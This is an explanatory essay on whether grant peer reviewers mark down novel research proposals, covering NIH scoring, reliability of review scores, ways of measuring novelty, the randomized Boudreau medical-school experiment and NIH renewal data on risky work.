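# Peer Review and Novel Research Proposals: Do Reviewers Mark Down New Ideas?

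## How are research proposals scored, and what would count as a penalty on novelty?

In grant peer review, research funders ask experts to judge applications before deciding which to support. Academic science is usually funded this way. In medical research, peer review allocates more than 95% of funding, according to a literature review cited in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026). The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends around $50 billion a year on health research, about 80% of it through competitive grants.

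Critics of peer review say that reviewers mark down new ideas and favour work resembling their own. Both claims are about scores, so a researcher testing them has to know how reviewers arrive at a score and what score an equally good but more familiar proposal would have received.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Whether reviewers mark down new ideas matters in this field because researchers disagree about which approaches will work, and a review process that favours familiar ideas could leave a useful approach unfunded.

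### From application to decision

When a biologist applies to NIH for an R01, the agency's standard multi-year project grant, the application goes to a panel of experts called a study section. A few members read it closely as assigned reviewers. NIH (2025) asks them whether the project should be done, whether it can be done well, and whether the expertise and resources are in place to do it. Scores run from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). Reviewers consider novelty under the first question, along with what the field would learn if the project succeeded, so on paper a new idea should help an applicant.

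The panel then meets. Under NIH's *Reviewer Guide*, the chair announces the application, members with a conflict of interest step out, and the assigned reviewers state their preliminary scores for "overall impact" and then explain them. The first reviewer has three or four minutes and focuses on what most affected the score. The importance of the research is supposed to carry the most weight. *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes* (Cobb, 2026) describes the final score as the panel mean, which is the average across all voting reviewers, not just the assigned ones. Where applicable, NIH also gives the application a percentile rank.

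Averaging can lower the rank of a proposal that divides a panel. If all ten members give a proposal a 3, its mean is 3.0. If five members give another proposal a 1 and five give it a 6, its mean is 3.5 and it ranks lower, even though half the panel thought it exceptional.

Until the end of 2025, about half of NIH's institutes and centres used a payline, or funding line, to decide which applications to fund, according to FASEB, a federation of US biology societies. A payline is a cutoff score, and institutes funded nearly every application that beat it, as Virginia Tech's *National Institutes of Health Changes to Funding Paylines* (2025) explains. In November 2025, NIH (2025) announced a new funding strategy, which took effect in January 2026 and does not allow paylines. Applications still go through two levels of peer review. Programme staff then draw up funding plans, and institute directors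 make the final choice, weighing factors such as career stage, geographic balance and available funds (NIH, 2026). Older NIH records therefore come from a system in which a slightly worse score could lose an applicant the grant at many institutes, while the new rules tie funding less closely to scores.

Other funders ask the panel to agree on a score instead of averaging votes. In the European Union's Marie Curie Actions, three raters score each proposal alone, then meet to agree on a joint score. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, compared the two stages for 24,897 proposals from 2007 to 2013. The joint score followed the average of the individual scores very closely, even where the raters had disagreed. In such a programme, a penalty on novelty large enough to change many outcomes should show up in the scores reviewers give before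 they meet.

### How noisy the scores are

Reviewers of the same application often disagree, which limits what any study of novelty can detect. The largest recent evidence comes from Norway, where Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four funders between 2013 and 2024. They analysed the 89,284 reviews that met conditions set beforehand. All the reviewers used a scale from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent).

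They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. The rest comes from who happened to review them and from other circumstances. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging several reviews cancels some of the noise, and the funders' actual averages, based on three to five reviews per application, had a reliability between 0.50 and 0.65. Researchers commonly require 0.75 to call a measurement good.

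A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, shows how many reviewers that would take. If *r* is the reliability of one review, the average of *k* reviews has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

At the Norwegian Cancer Society, *r* was 0.29. With seven reviewers, the result is 2.03 / 2.74, or 0.74, and with eight it is 2.32 / 3.03, or 0.77, so the society would need eight. Foundation Dam, a health funder with an *r* of 0.18, would need 14. Few funders could find that many reviewers for every application.

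Reliability can be low even when reviewers give similar scores. Dam's reviewers disagreed less than those at the other three funders, yet Dam had the lowest reliability for a single review. Its scores were bunched together, and when most applications score within a point of each other, small disagreements are enough to change their ranking.

Hesselberg and colleagues found little evidence that harsh and lenient reviewers explain the disagreement in scores. Stable tendencies of individual reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and adjusting every score for its reviewer's usual strictness reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Differences between applications accounted for 24.1%, meaning that some applications divided their reviewers more than others did, and 55.2% was left over as variation within applications. The Norwegian data contain no measure of novelty, so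 they can't show whether the divisive applications were the novel ones. Specialist reviewers, whom funders chose for their knowledge of the topic, disagreed about 15% more than average, contrary to the researchers' prediction. This may be because specialists know more about the points on which informed people differ. They may also have received the hardest applications.

Random variation in scores that affects novel and familiar proposals equally cannot create a penalty on novelty, but it can easily hide one, so a small study that finds no penalty is weak evidence that there is none. Individual scores in the Norwegian data had a standard deviation of 1.08 points. With that much variation, a study would need about 290 independent reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point gap between novel and familiar proposals, at a 5% false-positive rate. It would need about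 1,800 in each group to detect a gap of a tenth of a point.

### Novelty, risk, distance and quality

A reviewer who calls a proposal "too speculative" could be referring to its novelty, risk, intellectual distance or quality. Novelty is how far a proposal departs from earlier published work. Risk is uncertainty about whether the project will succeed. Intellectual distance is how little the proposal overlaps with the reviewer's own field. Quality depends on whether the question is worth answering and whether this team could answer it with these methods. Tham (2017), a review of measures of innovative science, also treats risk, novelty and distance as separate.

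Novel work can be quite safe. Suppose a hospital has stored blood from patients with a rare eye disease, and researchers propose testing it for a particular protein made by gut bacteria. Nobody has tested such samples for this protein, so the combination of topics is new. But a standard laboratory kit can do the test, which will almost certainly work, and either result will be informative. Now suppose another team proposes one more large trial of a type of drug that has already been tried several times against the same disease. Nothing in this proposal is new, but the earlier results were mixed, so nobody can say how the trial will turn out.

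Distance depends on the reviewer as well as the proposal. The eye-disease study is close to the work of an eye specialist and far from that of a heart surgeon, but its novelty is the same whoever reads it. Novelty and distance may still go together, because an idea that joins two fields for the first time probably lies partly outside the expertise of anyone available to review it. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) mention in *The geography of novel and atypical research* that scores may be low because reviewers misread proposals that go beyond what they know. If so, an apparent penalty on novelty could be an effect of distance.

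Ke and colleagues also separate novelty from impact. A paper's novelty is fixed when its authors produce it, whereas its impact depends on how other scientists receive it, sometimes many years later.

### Ways to measure novelty

*A review of novelty measurement* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) describes novel studies as those that contribute something new to human knowledge. Researchers can't measure that directly, so they count signs of it in keywords, references or text.

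The keyword method is the easiest to follow. In biomedicine it uses MeSH terms, a standard vocabulary for labelling papers by subject. Researchers list every possible pair of keywords on a proposal, search earlier papers for each pair, and calculate the share of pairs that no earlier paper contains. A proposal with *n* keywords has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose the eye-disease study has four keywords, which makes six pairs, and a search gives these results:

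| Pair of keywords | Found together in an earlier paper? |
|---|---|
| Eye disease + blood proteins | Yes |
| Eye disease + gut bacteria | No |
| Eye disease + immunoassay (the laboratory method) | No |
| Blood proteins + gut bacteria | Yes |
| Blood proteins + immunoassay | Yes |
| Gut bacteria + immunoassay | Yes |

Two of the six pairs are new, so the novelty score is 2/6, or 0.33. One weakness is that the score can change even when the science does not. Adding a fifth, very common keyword such as "adult", which earlier papers have already paired with the other four, raises the number of pairs to ten and lowers the score to 2/10, or 0.20. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012) relied on new keyword pairs in an experiment at a medical school.

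Another approach looks at pairs of journals in a paper's reference list. Uzzi and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2013, and Ke and colleagues describe how it works. For each pair, the researcher takes the number of times papers cite the two journals together, subtracts the number expected by chance, and divides the result by the standard deviation expected by chance. If chance predicts 100 joint citations with a standard deviation of 10, and the real number is 70, the pair scores −3, which is unusual. A paper's novelty is the score at the 10th percentile of all its pairs, near the unusual end. The median score measures how conventional the paper is overall. This method measures how rare a combination is, while the keyword method checks whether it has ever occurred.

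References are an indirect guide to ideas, though. Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2023) point out in *Tracing the Endless Scientific Frontier in Publication Text* that authors cite some works that had little influence on them, and that novelty scores based on citations partly reflect how interdisciplinary a paper is. A paper that draws on two disciplines can get a high score without containing a new idea.

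Text-distance methods convert the text of each document into a long list of numbers that represents its content, then calculate how far the document lies from earlier ones. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested such methods by altering the set of earlier papers used for comparison. Adding a copy of the paper being scored should lower its novelty score. With two of the distance methods, it almost always did, even when the copy was a paraphrase. The researchers then took a quarter of a paper's claims, reworded them and scattered them across different earlier papers. The two methods' scores fell in only 66% and 53% of these cases. Distance methods are therefore good at finding near-duplicates but much worse at detecting that the separate parts of an idea already exist. Arleo, in *Can AI tell if your research is actually new?*, notes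 that odd jargon can also make an ordinary paper look novel by placing it far from earlier papers.

The remaining option is to ask experts how novel the work is. Experts can recognise a new argument made in familiar words, which keyword counts cannot do. But their novelty ratings may reflect their general opinion of the work. Liu and Zhai found that novelty ratings at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, closely matched decisions to accept or reject. Using reviewers' ratings to test whether reviewers treat novelty fairly is also circular. A reviewer who dislikes an unfamiliar idea may call it unoriginal, which removes the proposal from the group of novel proposals the study was meant to examine.

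### The Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge

For years researchers used these measures without knowing how well they matched human judgement. Shibayama (2026) describes their validation as limited, with some tests relying on weak stand-ins for novelty, such as whether a Nobel laureate wrote the paper. In September 2025 the UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies how science works, launched the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge. It offered £300,000 to the team whose automatic scores best reproduced experts' ratings of published papers.

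*Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project* (Anajama, 2026) reports that more than 41,000 experts rated 37,480 recent papers across all disciplines. The organisers did not give the experts a fixed definition of novelty, so a new theory, a new dataset or a new combination of old ideas could all count. Thirty teams then tried to predict the ratings without seeing them.

A team from Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, won in June 2026 with a system called LENS. Demes (2026) explains the procedure in *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?* A large language model reads the paper and some of the works it cites, and reconstructs what the field knew and which questions were open at the time. It then gathers and weighs arguments for and against the paper's novelty, and produces a score from 0 to 100 with an uncertainty range and a written justification.

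LENS came closer to the experts than its rivals did, but a ranking does not show how close, and Anajama's account of the results gives no figure. LENS also measures more than departure from earlier work. "For us, novelty does not simply mean dissimilarity," says Samuel Kieling of the winning team in *AI identifies scientific novelty* (2026). For him, it means a paper's contribution to scientific progress. That is reasonable to measure, but it includes part of what reviewers mean by quality, which makes it harder to compare novel and familiar work of *equal* quality.

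Proposals present a further difficulty because the Jülich team has validated its method only on journal articles, as Demes notes, and articles report results that proposals do not yet have. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports a test at an earlier stage of research, in which language models judged the novelty of research questions, some written by models and some taken from real papers. The judges strongly preferred the model-written questions, while experts in the field preferred the ones from the papers, which they found broader and less obvious. The test did not include LENS, so it does not show that LENS would fail on proposals, but it gives some reason not to assume that LENS would succeed.

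The use of such scores may spread anyway. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, asked its users in autumn 2026 whether it should publish a novelty score for the works it lists. Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026) reports that the Metascience Unit said in October it wanted similar indicators for rigour and impact.

### What evidence a penalty requires

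A novelty penalty is a lower score, or a lower chance of funding, for a more novel proposal than for an otherwise comparable, less novel one. In the simplest form, on a scale where higher is better,

score = *Q* + *βN* + noise,

where *Q* is the proposal's quality apart from its novelty, *N* is its novelty, and *β* is the effect of novelty on the score. There is a penalty if *β* is negative. The words "apart from its novelty" are needed because funders such as NIH tell reviewers to count innovation as a merit.

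Nobody observes *Q*. Suppose that on the Norwegian scale familiar proposals average 5.0 and novel ones 4.5. If the two groups are equally good, reviewers have taken half a point off for novelty. If the novel proposals are half a point weaker, perhaps because the applicants have had less practice with the methods, there is no penalty. If they are half a point better, the penalty is a full point. The same two averages fit all three cases, so neither a gap in raw scores nor the lack of one can show whether reviewers penalize novelty.

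Researchers can use stand-ins for quality, such as the applicant's record or the project's later success. Later success is hard to use because rejected projects often never happen. Citations are a biased measure of it because highly novel papers tend to gain recognition late, as Wang and colleagues found in a 2017 study summarised by Ke and colleagues. Researchers who count citations after only a few years will underrate these papers, and may conclude that reviewers were right to score the proposals low.

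When several reviewers score the same proposal, its quality cannot explain why those close to the topic score it differently from those far from it. A reviewer's distance from the topic is easier to study than novelty, because a proposal's novelty is also the same for all its reviewers, so comparing their scores cannot isolate its effect. Assigning reviewers at random prevents a funder from sending unusual proposals to unusually strict people, but novel and familiar proposals may still differ in quality. To separate novelty from quality, an experimenter would need two versions of one proposal that differ only in the novelty of the idea. Such pairs are hard to write, because changing the idea usually also changes its chance of working.

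## Do reviewers score novel proposals lower when assignment is random?

An experimenter can at least assign reviewers to proposals at random. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) did this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, using a real competition at a US medical school, the same one that supplied the data for their 2012 working paper. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field and to the most novel proposals, but the second finding depends heavily on how the researchers adjusted for other differences between proposals.

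### The competition

The medical school wanted ideas for research on an endocrine (hormonal) disease, which the wording of the score form suggests was type 1 diabetes. The researchers worked with its administrators to split the competition into two stages. People first submitted ideas and hypotheses, and the 12 best each won $2,500. The school then offered $1 million in seed grants for work that built on the winning ideas. The experiment covers only the first stage, so it tests how reviewers judge research at a very early stage of development.

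The university's president invited entries by email, and the organisers encouraged "out of the box" ideas. They received 150 proposals, 72 of them from inside the university. Each had a single author and was about six pages long. Applicants did not have to supply preliminary results, a common requirement that can disadvantage people with untried ideas.

The researchers wanted some reviewers who worked close to the topic and others who worked further from it, so they invited 180 members of the medical faculty in three equal groups. The first group had published on the disease, the second had not but had coauthored a paper with someone who had, and the third had done neither. The 142 who accepted had published an average of 101 papers each, roughly ten times as many as the applicants. About two-thirds had never published on the disease, which made the group much more mixed than an ordinary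 panel.

The researchers randomly divided the proposals into ten blocks of 15 and randomly assigned one block to each of the 142 reviewers. This produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, an average of 14.2 reviews per proposal. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was reading it, and they never met to discuss it. Applicants did not know who their reviewers were. In 39 pairs the reviewer and the applicant worked at the same hospital, and in 11 they had written papers together. Boudreau and colleagues checked these pairs in 2012 and found no detectable difference in their scores. This suggests that the anonymity held, although only a large effect would have been detectable with so few pairs.

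Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest) for its impact on patients, care or research. The full question, printed in the working paper, was about the impact of research that "successfully" followed the proposed approach, so a reviewer who took it literally would have ignored the chance of failure. The average score was 5.7, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Differences between proposals accounted for 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between reviewers for 19%.

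### Reviewers close to the topic were harsher

A librarian labelled every proposal with MeSH keywords, and the researchers counted the same keywords on each reviewer's own papers. A reviewer was close to a proposal if the two sets of keywords overlapped heavily. The researchers then ranked all the reviewer-proposal pairs from closest to most distant and expressed each pair's distance as a percentile.

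In their simplest regression, reviewers who had not published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had, with a standard error of 0.12. (An estimate more than about two standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to chance.) The gap was still 0.37 when the researchers gave every proposal its own baseline score, so that the regression compared only reviewers who had read the same proposal.

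They then added the percentile measure. Moving from the closest pair to the most distant raised the predicted score by 1.10 points, with a standard error of 0.19. In their strictest version, each reviewer also had a baseline, to allow for some people being harsher than others:

score = proposal baseline + reviewer baseline + 0.86 × distance + noise

The 0.86 estimate has a standard error of 0.33. Distance here runs from 0 to 1, so a reviewer at the 90th percentile of distance would score a proposal about 0.7 points higher than an equally strict reviewer at the 10th.

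The lower figure is safer to rely on because reviewers with long publication lists tended both to be closer to the proposals by this measure and to give lower scores. Without reviewer baselines, some of the apparent effect of closeness could come from senior researchers' tendency to score lower.

Boudreau and colleagues call this effect causal, and the design supports them, because reviewers were assigned at random and nobody could have sent the weak proposals to the specialists. These reviewers were hardest on work that resembled their own, which is the opposite of what critics of peer review usually allege. A study of NIH committees by the economist Danielle Li points the other way, as Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge, but those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications together.

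An effect of this size can change who wins. When the researchers re-ranked the proposals using only the score from each proposal's closest reviewer, the average proposal moved 31.8 places. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places on average, so the closest reviewers agreed only modestly with the group. Part of the difference is noise in any single person's score. When the researchers adjusted the close reviewers' scores for strictness and distance, the two rankings moved further apart among the best proposals, which they took as a sign that specialists notice differences others miss. They had no record of how the projects turned out, so they could not check which ranking was better.

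### The estimate for novelty

The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that were new to PubMed, a database of medical research. The average proposal had about 12 keywords, which make 66 pairs. According to the working paper, 16% of a proposal's pairs were new on average, and the highest share was 47%. About a tenth of the observations had no new pairs. For the 2016 paper, the researchers also converted these shares into percentiles.

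The regression they had used for distance does not work for novelty, because a baseline for each proposal would absorb the effect completely. The researchers had to compare different proposals and adjust for whatever else might make one score better than another. They adjusted for:

- the strictness of each reviewer
- the number of keywords and which topics they covered
- the applicant's publications and citations, as a stand-in for quality
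- the proposal's length, references and figures, and whether it had an introduction

With these controls, the coefficient on novelty was −2.67, with a standard error of 0.64. If the relationship is linear, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points below the least novel one when the two are alike in every other respect the researchers measured, which is a very large gap on a ten-point scale. This result is still an adjusted correlation, because random assignment does not make novel and familiar proposals equally good.

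A straight line also fits poorly. When the researchers allowed for a curve, scores rose with novelty at the low end and fell among the most novel fifth of proposals. Reviewers may want some originality but mark down ideas that go too far. In the 2012 analysis of all 150 proposals, however, scores fell as novelty rose across the whole range, in close to a straight line. The most novel proposals did worst in both analyses, but the results differ on whether a little novelty helps.

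### How much depends on the controls

The researchers had the applicant's publication record only for some proposals from inside the university, which left 689 of the 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. At 14.2 reviews each, that is about 49 proposals. But 72 proposals came from inside the university, which should have produced about 1,020 pairs. Boudreau and colleagues describe the 689 as the submissions from within the university and do not explain the shortfall. The most novel fifth of 49 proposals is about ten, so a few unusual ones could strongly influence the result.

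Without any controls, the coefficient is only −0.25 (standard error 0.20), according to a footnote in the published paper, and is indistinguishable from zero. This estimate probably uses all 2,130 pairs, because its standard error is about right for a sample of that size and the raw correlation between novelty and score in the full data (−0.03) implies almost the same slope. If so, both the controls and the change of sample could have contributed to the tenfold difference between −0.25 and −2.67.

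Boudreau and colleagues find it reassuring that adding controls generally made the penalty for novelty larger. If novel proposals scored badly only because weaker researchers wrote them, adjusting for the researcher's record should have shrunk the penalty. Adding three further measures of that record instead took the estimate to −3.10. They also point out that their controls explained 43% of the variation in scores, almost as much as the 48% in their strictest model of distance, which gave every proposal its own baseline. They conclude that an unmeasured difference between proposals is unlikely to have produced the result.

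There is a good reason to want at least one of these controls. Proposals with many keywords tended to have more new pairs, and they also tended to score higher. A raw comparison therefore hides some of any penalty on novelty. In the working paper, adjusting for the number of keywords alone moved the estimate from −1.53 to −2.38. (These figures use the share of new pairs instead of percentiles, so they are not directly comparable with −2.67.)

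The argument that little variation is left is weaker, because a long list of controls will explain most of the differences among 49 proposals even if the controls are meaningless. In 2012, the researchers used 27 measures of the applicant's record and reported that these and novelty together accounted for 71% of the explainable differences between proposals. But 27 columns of random numbers would account, on average, for about 56% of the differences among 49 proposals (27/48). The 2016 regression also includes variables for individual keywords. Boudreau and colleagues do not say how many, but their working paper had 75 for 150 proposals, and 49 proposals could not support that many.

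Some of the other coefficients in the 2016 regression are hard to believe. Each extra publication by the applicant lowers the predicted score by 0.15 points. Applicants' publication counts had a standard deviation of 24, so an applicant one standard deviation above average would lose 3.6 points out of ten. Citations have a large effect in the opposite direction, and each figure in a proposal lowers the predicted score by more than a point. In the raw data, none of these features had a correlation above 0.07 with the score. When controls overlap as much as publications and citations do, and the sample is small, a regression can produce large effects that offset one another. This may also have inflated the coefficient on novelty.

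To compare the versions, we can convert every estimate into the points a proposal loses when its novelty rises by one standard deviation. The conversion below uses the full-sample standard deviation of novelty.

| Version | Pairs | Adjusted for | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Probably 2,130 | Nothing | 0.07 |
| 2012 | 2,130 | Nothing | 0.17 |
| 2012 | 2,130 | Keyword count, reviewer strictness | 0.24 |
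| 2012 | 689 | Keyword count, reviewer strictness | 0.37 |
| 2012 | 689 | The same, plus 27 measures of the applicant's record | 0.33 |
| 2016 | 689 | All the controls in the main regression | 0.77 |

Every estimate is negative, which is some evidence for a penalty, but the largest is about 11 times the smallest. The 2012 paper's headline figure comes from the third row. Boudreau and colleagues subtracted 0.24 points from each proposal in turn and found that it fell an average of 6.8 places out of 150, or 4.5 percentile ranks. A drop of that size would matter mainly to proposals near a funding line. The published estimate is about three times as large, but it uses a third of the proposals and many more controls, so the earlier figure is the better guide to the size of any penalty.

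Even the earlier figure is less certain than it looks. Fourteen reviews of one proposal provide 14 opinions but only one value of novelty, so they contain much less information about novelty than reviews of 14 different proposals would. Researchers can correct for this by multiplying the standard error by

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of reviews per proposal and *ρ* is the correlation between the unexplained parts of two scores for the same proposal. Neither version mentions such a correction. In the 2012 data, *m* is 14.2 and *ρ* is about one-third, which gives a multiplier of 2.3. The standard error of the headline estimate, −2.21 before conversion, would rise from about 0.5 to 1.15. The estimate would then be slightly less than two standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

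The same rough correction raises the standard error of the 2016 estimate from 0.64 to about 0.95, which leaves the estimate of −2.67 nearly three standard errors below zero. But *ρ* is low in that regression because the controls fit the 49 proposals so closely, and some of that fit is probably chance. The experiment therefore makes a penalty on very novel proposals plausible but does not establish it. A repeat would need many more proposals, since adding reviewers for each one would barely reduce the uncertainty.

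### Three explanations

Boudreau and colleagues compare three accounts of why scores might vary with distance and novelty.

The first is private interest. A reviewer might boost work in their own field to attract money and attention to it, or mark down a rival who could take those away. The researchers argue that reviewers protecting their own area should treat familiar ideas and nearby topics alike, since both resemble what they already do, but familiar ideas scored higher and nearby topics scored lower. The penalty on novelty was also no larger when the reviewer worked close to the topic, as it would be if reviewers felt threatened only by work that is both nearby and new. Scores did not drop suddenly for the closest proposals either, as they might if reviewers were singling out direct competitors.

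The researchers also estimated the effect of distance separately for each reviewer. The effects averaged 1.48 with a standard deviation of 0.61, which implies that fewer than 1% of reviewers favored nearby work. Seniority and gender made no detectable difference.

These tests suggest that a few self-interested reviewers don't drive the result. They do less to rule out a mild rivalry that all reviewers feel and that grows steadily with closeness, because that would produce the same straight line. The test for work that was both close and novel was also imprecise. Its estimate was −0.38 with a standard error of 1.06, so the data are compatible with a difference of about two points in either direction.

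The experiment's results fit poorly with noisy judgement, in which a score is the proposal's true quality plus an error that is larger for reviewers who know less. If that were the explanation, distant reviewers would disagree more but give the same scores on average. Instead, average scores changed with distance while their spread did not, and the spread did not change with novelty either. In Norway, Hesselberg and colleagues found more disagreement among specialists, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that disagreement comes mainly from ignorance. The experiment also counts against the idea that cautious reviewers subtract points when they feel unsure, because distant reviewers, who presumably had more reason to feel unsure, gave *higher* scores.

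Boudreau and colleagues favour the limits of expert thinking as an explanation. A diabetes specialist reading a diabetes proposal might notice that the dose is wrong or that an earlier trial failed, while a heart surgeon might see only an appealing idea. If it takes more knowledge to spot flaws than merits, specialists will give lower scores. Psychologists have also found that expert judgement can fail in conditions unlike those in which it developed. A reviewer who interprets a very new idea using old assumptions may misread it and score it too low.

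This account fits both findings, but the researchers reached it largely by elimination. They did not ask reviewers what flaws they saw or test whether anyone had misunderstood a novel proposal. The account also needs two mechanisms, one for distance and one for novelty, so evidence for the first would not confirm the second. The researchers concede that a dislike of unknown odds could also explain the novelty result.

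The working paper also tested whether reviewers scored novel projects lower because they thought the projects were less likely to work. Reviewers had rated feasibility separately, and adjusting for those ratings reduced the penalty by 23%, from −2.21 to −1.70. Doubts about feasibility therefore seem to explain a minority of the penalty. Even that share is uncertain, because the feasibility ratings were closely correlated with the main scores (0.69), and reviewers who disliked a proposal may have marked it down on both.

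All of these accounts leave open whether the low scores were wrong. Boudreau and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out that very novel work is worth less on average, in which case the reviewers may have been right. They reply that novel projects should also have more variable results, so reviewers should have disagreed about them more than they did. This is not convincing, because reviewers can agree that a project is unlikely to succeed, just as people can agree on the odds of a lottery ticket whose payout varies enormously.

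### Attempts to repeat the findings

The distance result has held up in ordinary review. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, tested whether it would persist when reviewers knew the applicants' names. They analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications, written between 2009 and 2012 for an unnamed funder. The applications were full proposals with a median budget of $1.4 million. Two reviewers independently assessed each one and rated their own expertise on its subject.

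Reviewers who claimed the most expertise gave scores 0.84 points worse, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who claimed the least. The pattern was weaker among senior reviewers and for senior applicants, perhaps because a known track record made up for flaws in the plan. Scores also varied more among reviewers with more expertise, unlike at the medical school.

Gallo and colleagues could not assign reviewers at random, and nearly all their reviewers were specialists of some kind. Self-rated expertise is also a weaker measure than keywords, because reviewers who have just written a harsh review may be inclined to claim more expertise to support it. Still, they found a similar result at another funder, where names were visible and large sums were at stake, so the harshness of close reviewers was probably not peculiar to one medical school.

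No other team appears to have repeated the novelty test with random assignment, and Gallo and colleagues did not measure novelty. The nearest comparison is *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024), which examined real decisions on applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder. It found no statistically significant association between a proposal's estimated novelty and its chance of funding. The paper presents this as support for earlier evidence that funders select conventional ideas, but the result does not show that reviewers penalized novelty. Reviewers may have treated novelty neutrally, or novel applications may have been better than the rest and lost their advantage in review.

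## Do funding agencies support novel and risky work less often?

Funders' records cover tens of thousands of decisions, so they can reveal differences too small for an experiment with 150 proposals to detect. But nobody assigned projects to applicants at random. Funders also rarely let outsiders read the proposals they rejected, so most researchers have judged a proposal from papers the applicant published before or after submitting it. By these measures, risky projects and applicants with very unusual papers tend to do somewhat worse. In the largest study, however, grants on newer topics did better.

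### Four measures of risk at NIH

When an R01 grant ends, its holder can compete for a renewal. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examines whether riskier work is renewed less often. The study covers 103,164 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015, held by 37,222 researchers, with each cycle running from one competitive review to the next. About 45% of the cycles won renewal.

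Scientists have no agreed measure of risk, so Azoulay and Greenblatt calculated four from the papers that acknowledged each grant:

- extreme outcomes: the gap in citation percentile between the grant's most and least cited papers, so a project with one hit and one flop scores high
- disruption: how far later researchers cite the grant's work without also citing the earlier work it drew on
- pivoting: the share of keyword pairs in the grant's papers that the researcher had not used in the previous five years
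- standing out: the share of keyword pairs that appear in no other abstract funded by the same institute through the same study section that year

The disruption measure uses a published index. For any paper, let *a* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only its references. The index is

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

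If these numbers are 60, 20 and 20, the paper scores 0.4. A paper gets a negative score if later papers nearly always cite it together with its sources. Azoulay and Greenblatt ranked each grant's most disruptive paper against all PubMed papers from the same year.

They then compared renewal rates, adjusting for the researcher's age, gender, degree, citations and earlier NIH funding; the institution's NIH funding; the grant's year and length; and the institute and study section. The table gives the differences in percentage points. The two middle columns compare grants in the lowest and highest tenths on each measure with those in between.

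| Measure of risk | Lowest tenth | Highest tenth | Gap | Gap after also adjusting for the grant's papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Riskier grants did worse on all four measures. For extreme outcomes, the gap is about a fifth of the average renewal rate.

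The last column matters because a risky project may produce fewer or weaker papers, and a panel may refuse to renew it for that reason. Adjusting for the number of papers and the standing of the journals removes this part of the penalty. Without the adjustment, some of the gap could come from differences in researchers' ability. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore report results with and without it.

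The result for disruption is the weakest. After the adjustment, the most disruptive grants were renewed slightly more often than those in the middle, so the remaining gap comes entirely from the high renewal rate of the least disruptive ones. That group seems to be small, because the cut-offs for disruption are based on all papers in PubMed rather than on tenths of the grants. The measure of extreme outcomes has a different weakness, since a grant that produces more papers tends to have a wider range of citations, regardless of its risk.

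The result for pivoting is more robust, since the gap grows after the adjustment. Panels might still have penalized researchers for abandoning the plan that was funded. To check, Azoulay and Greenblatt split the grants by how much the original abstract overlapped with the researcher's earlier work. Researchers who had announced a change of direction and then made it faced about the same penalty as the rest.

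The overall penalty for risk appeared across NIH's institutes and stayed fairly stable over the decades. On most measures it was larger for researchers who were new to R01 funding or early in their careers.

### Newer topics did better

Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty separately from risk, as the share of keyword pairs that had first appeared in PubMed within the previous three years. Grants with a higher share won renewal more often. This advantage was about as large as the disadvantage for riskier grants, and accounting for novelty barely changed that disadvantage.

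Novelty was a poor proxy for risk in these data, because it correlated only moderately with pivoting (0.32) and almost not at all with disruption or extreme outcomes.

However, some penalties for risk were larger for more novel grants. A one-standard-deviation increase in pivoting lowered the chance of renewal by about 2.2 percentage points among grants with below-median novelty and by 3.5 points among those above the median. For standing out, the corresponding drops were 1.6 and 2.2 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The penalty for disruption was no larger in novel areas. The penalty for extreme outcomes was slightly larger above the median, but not when the researchers compared the most novel quarter with the rest.

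In the same estimates, above-median novelty added about 2.4 points to the chance of renewal for researchers who pivoted an average amount, but nothing for those whose keyword pairs were all new to them. NIH panels may therefore have welcomed new topics from applicants who already worked on related ones, and been more doubtful when the topic was also new to the applicant. Azoulay and Greenblatt see the steeper penalty for pivoting in novel areas as a sign that panels were too cautious, because the value of success there is hardest to predict.

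### What renewals can show

All these researchers had already won a grant, so the study provides little evidence about first applications, which succeed less often. In 2015, NIH funded 16.1% of applications for new grants of this kind, compared with 34.5% of applications for renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt could not see rejected proposals, and NIH destroys individual reviewers' scores to protect confidentiality.

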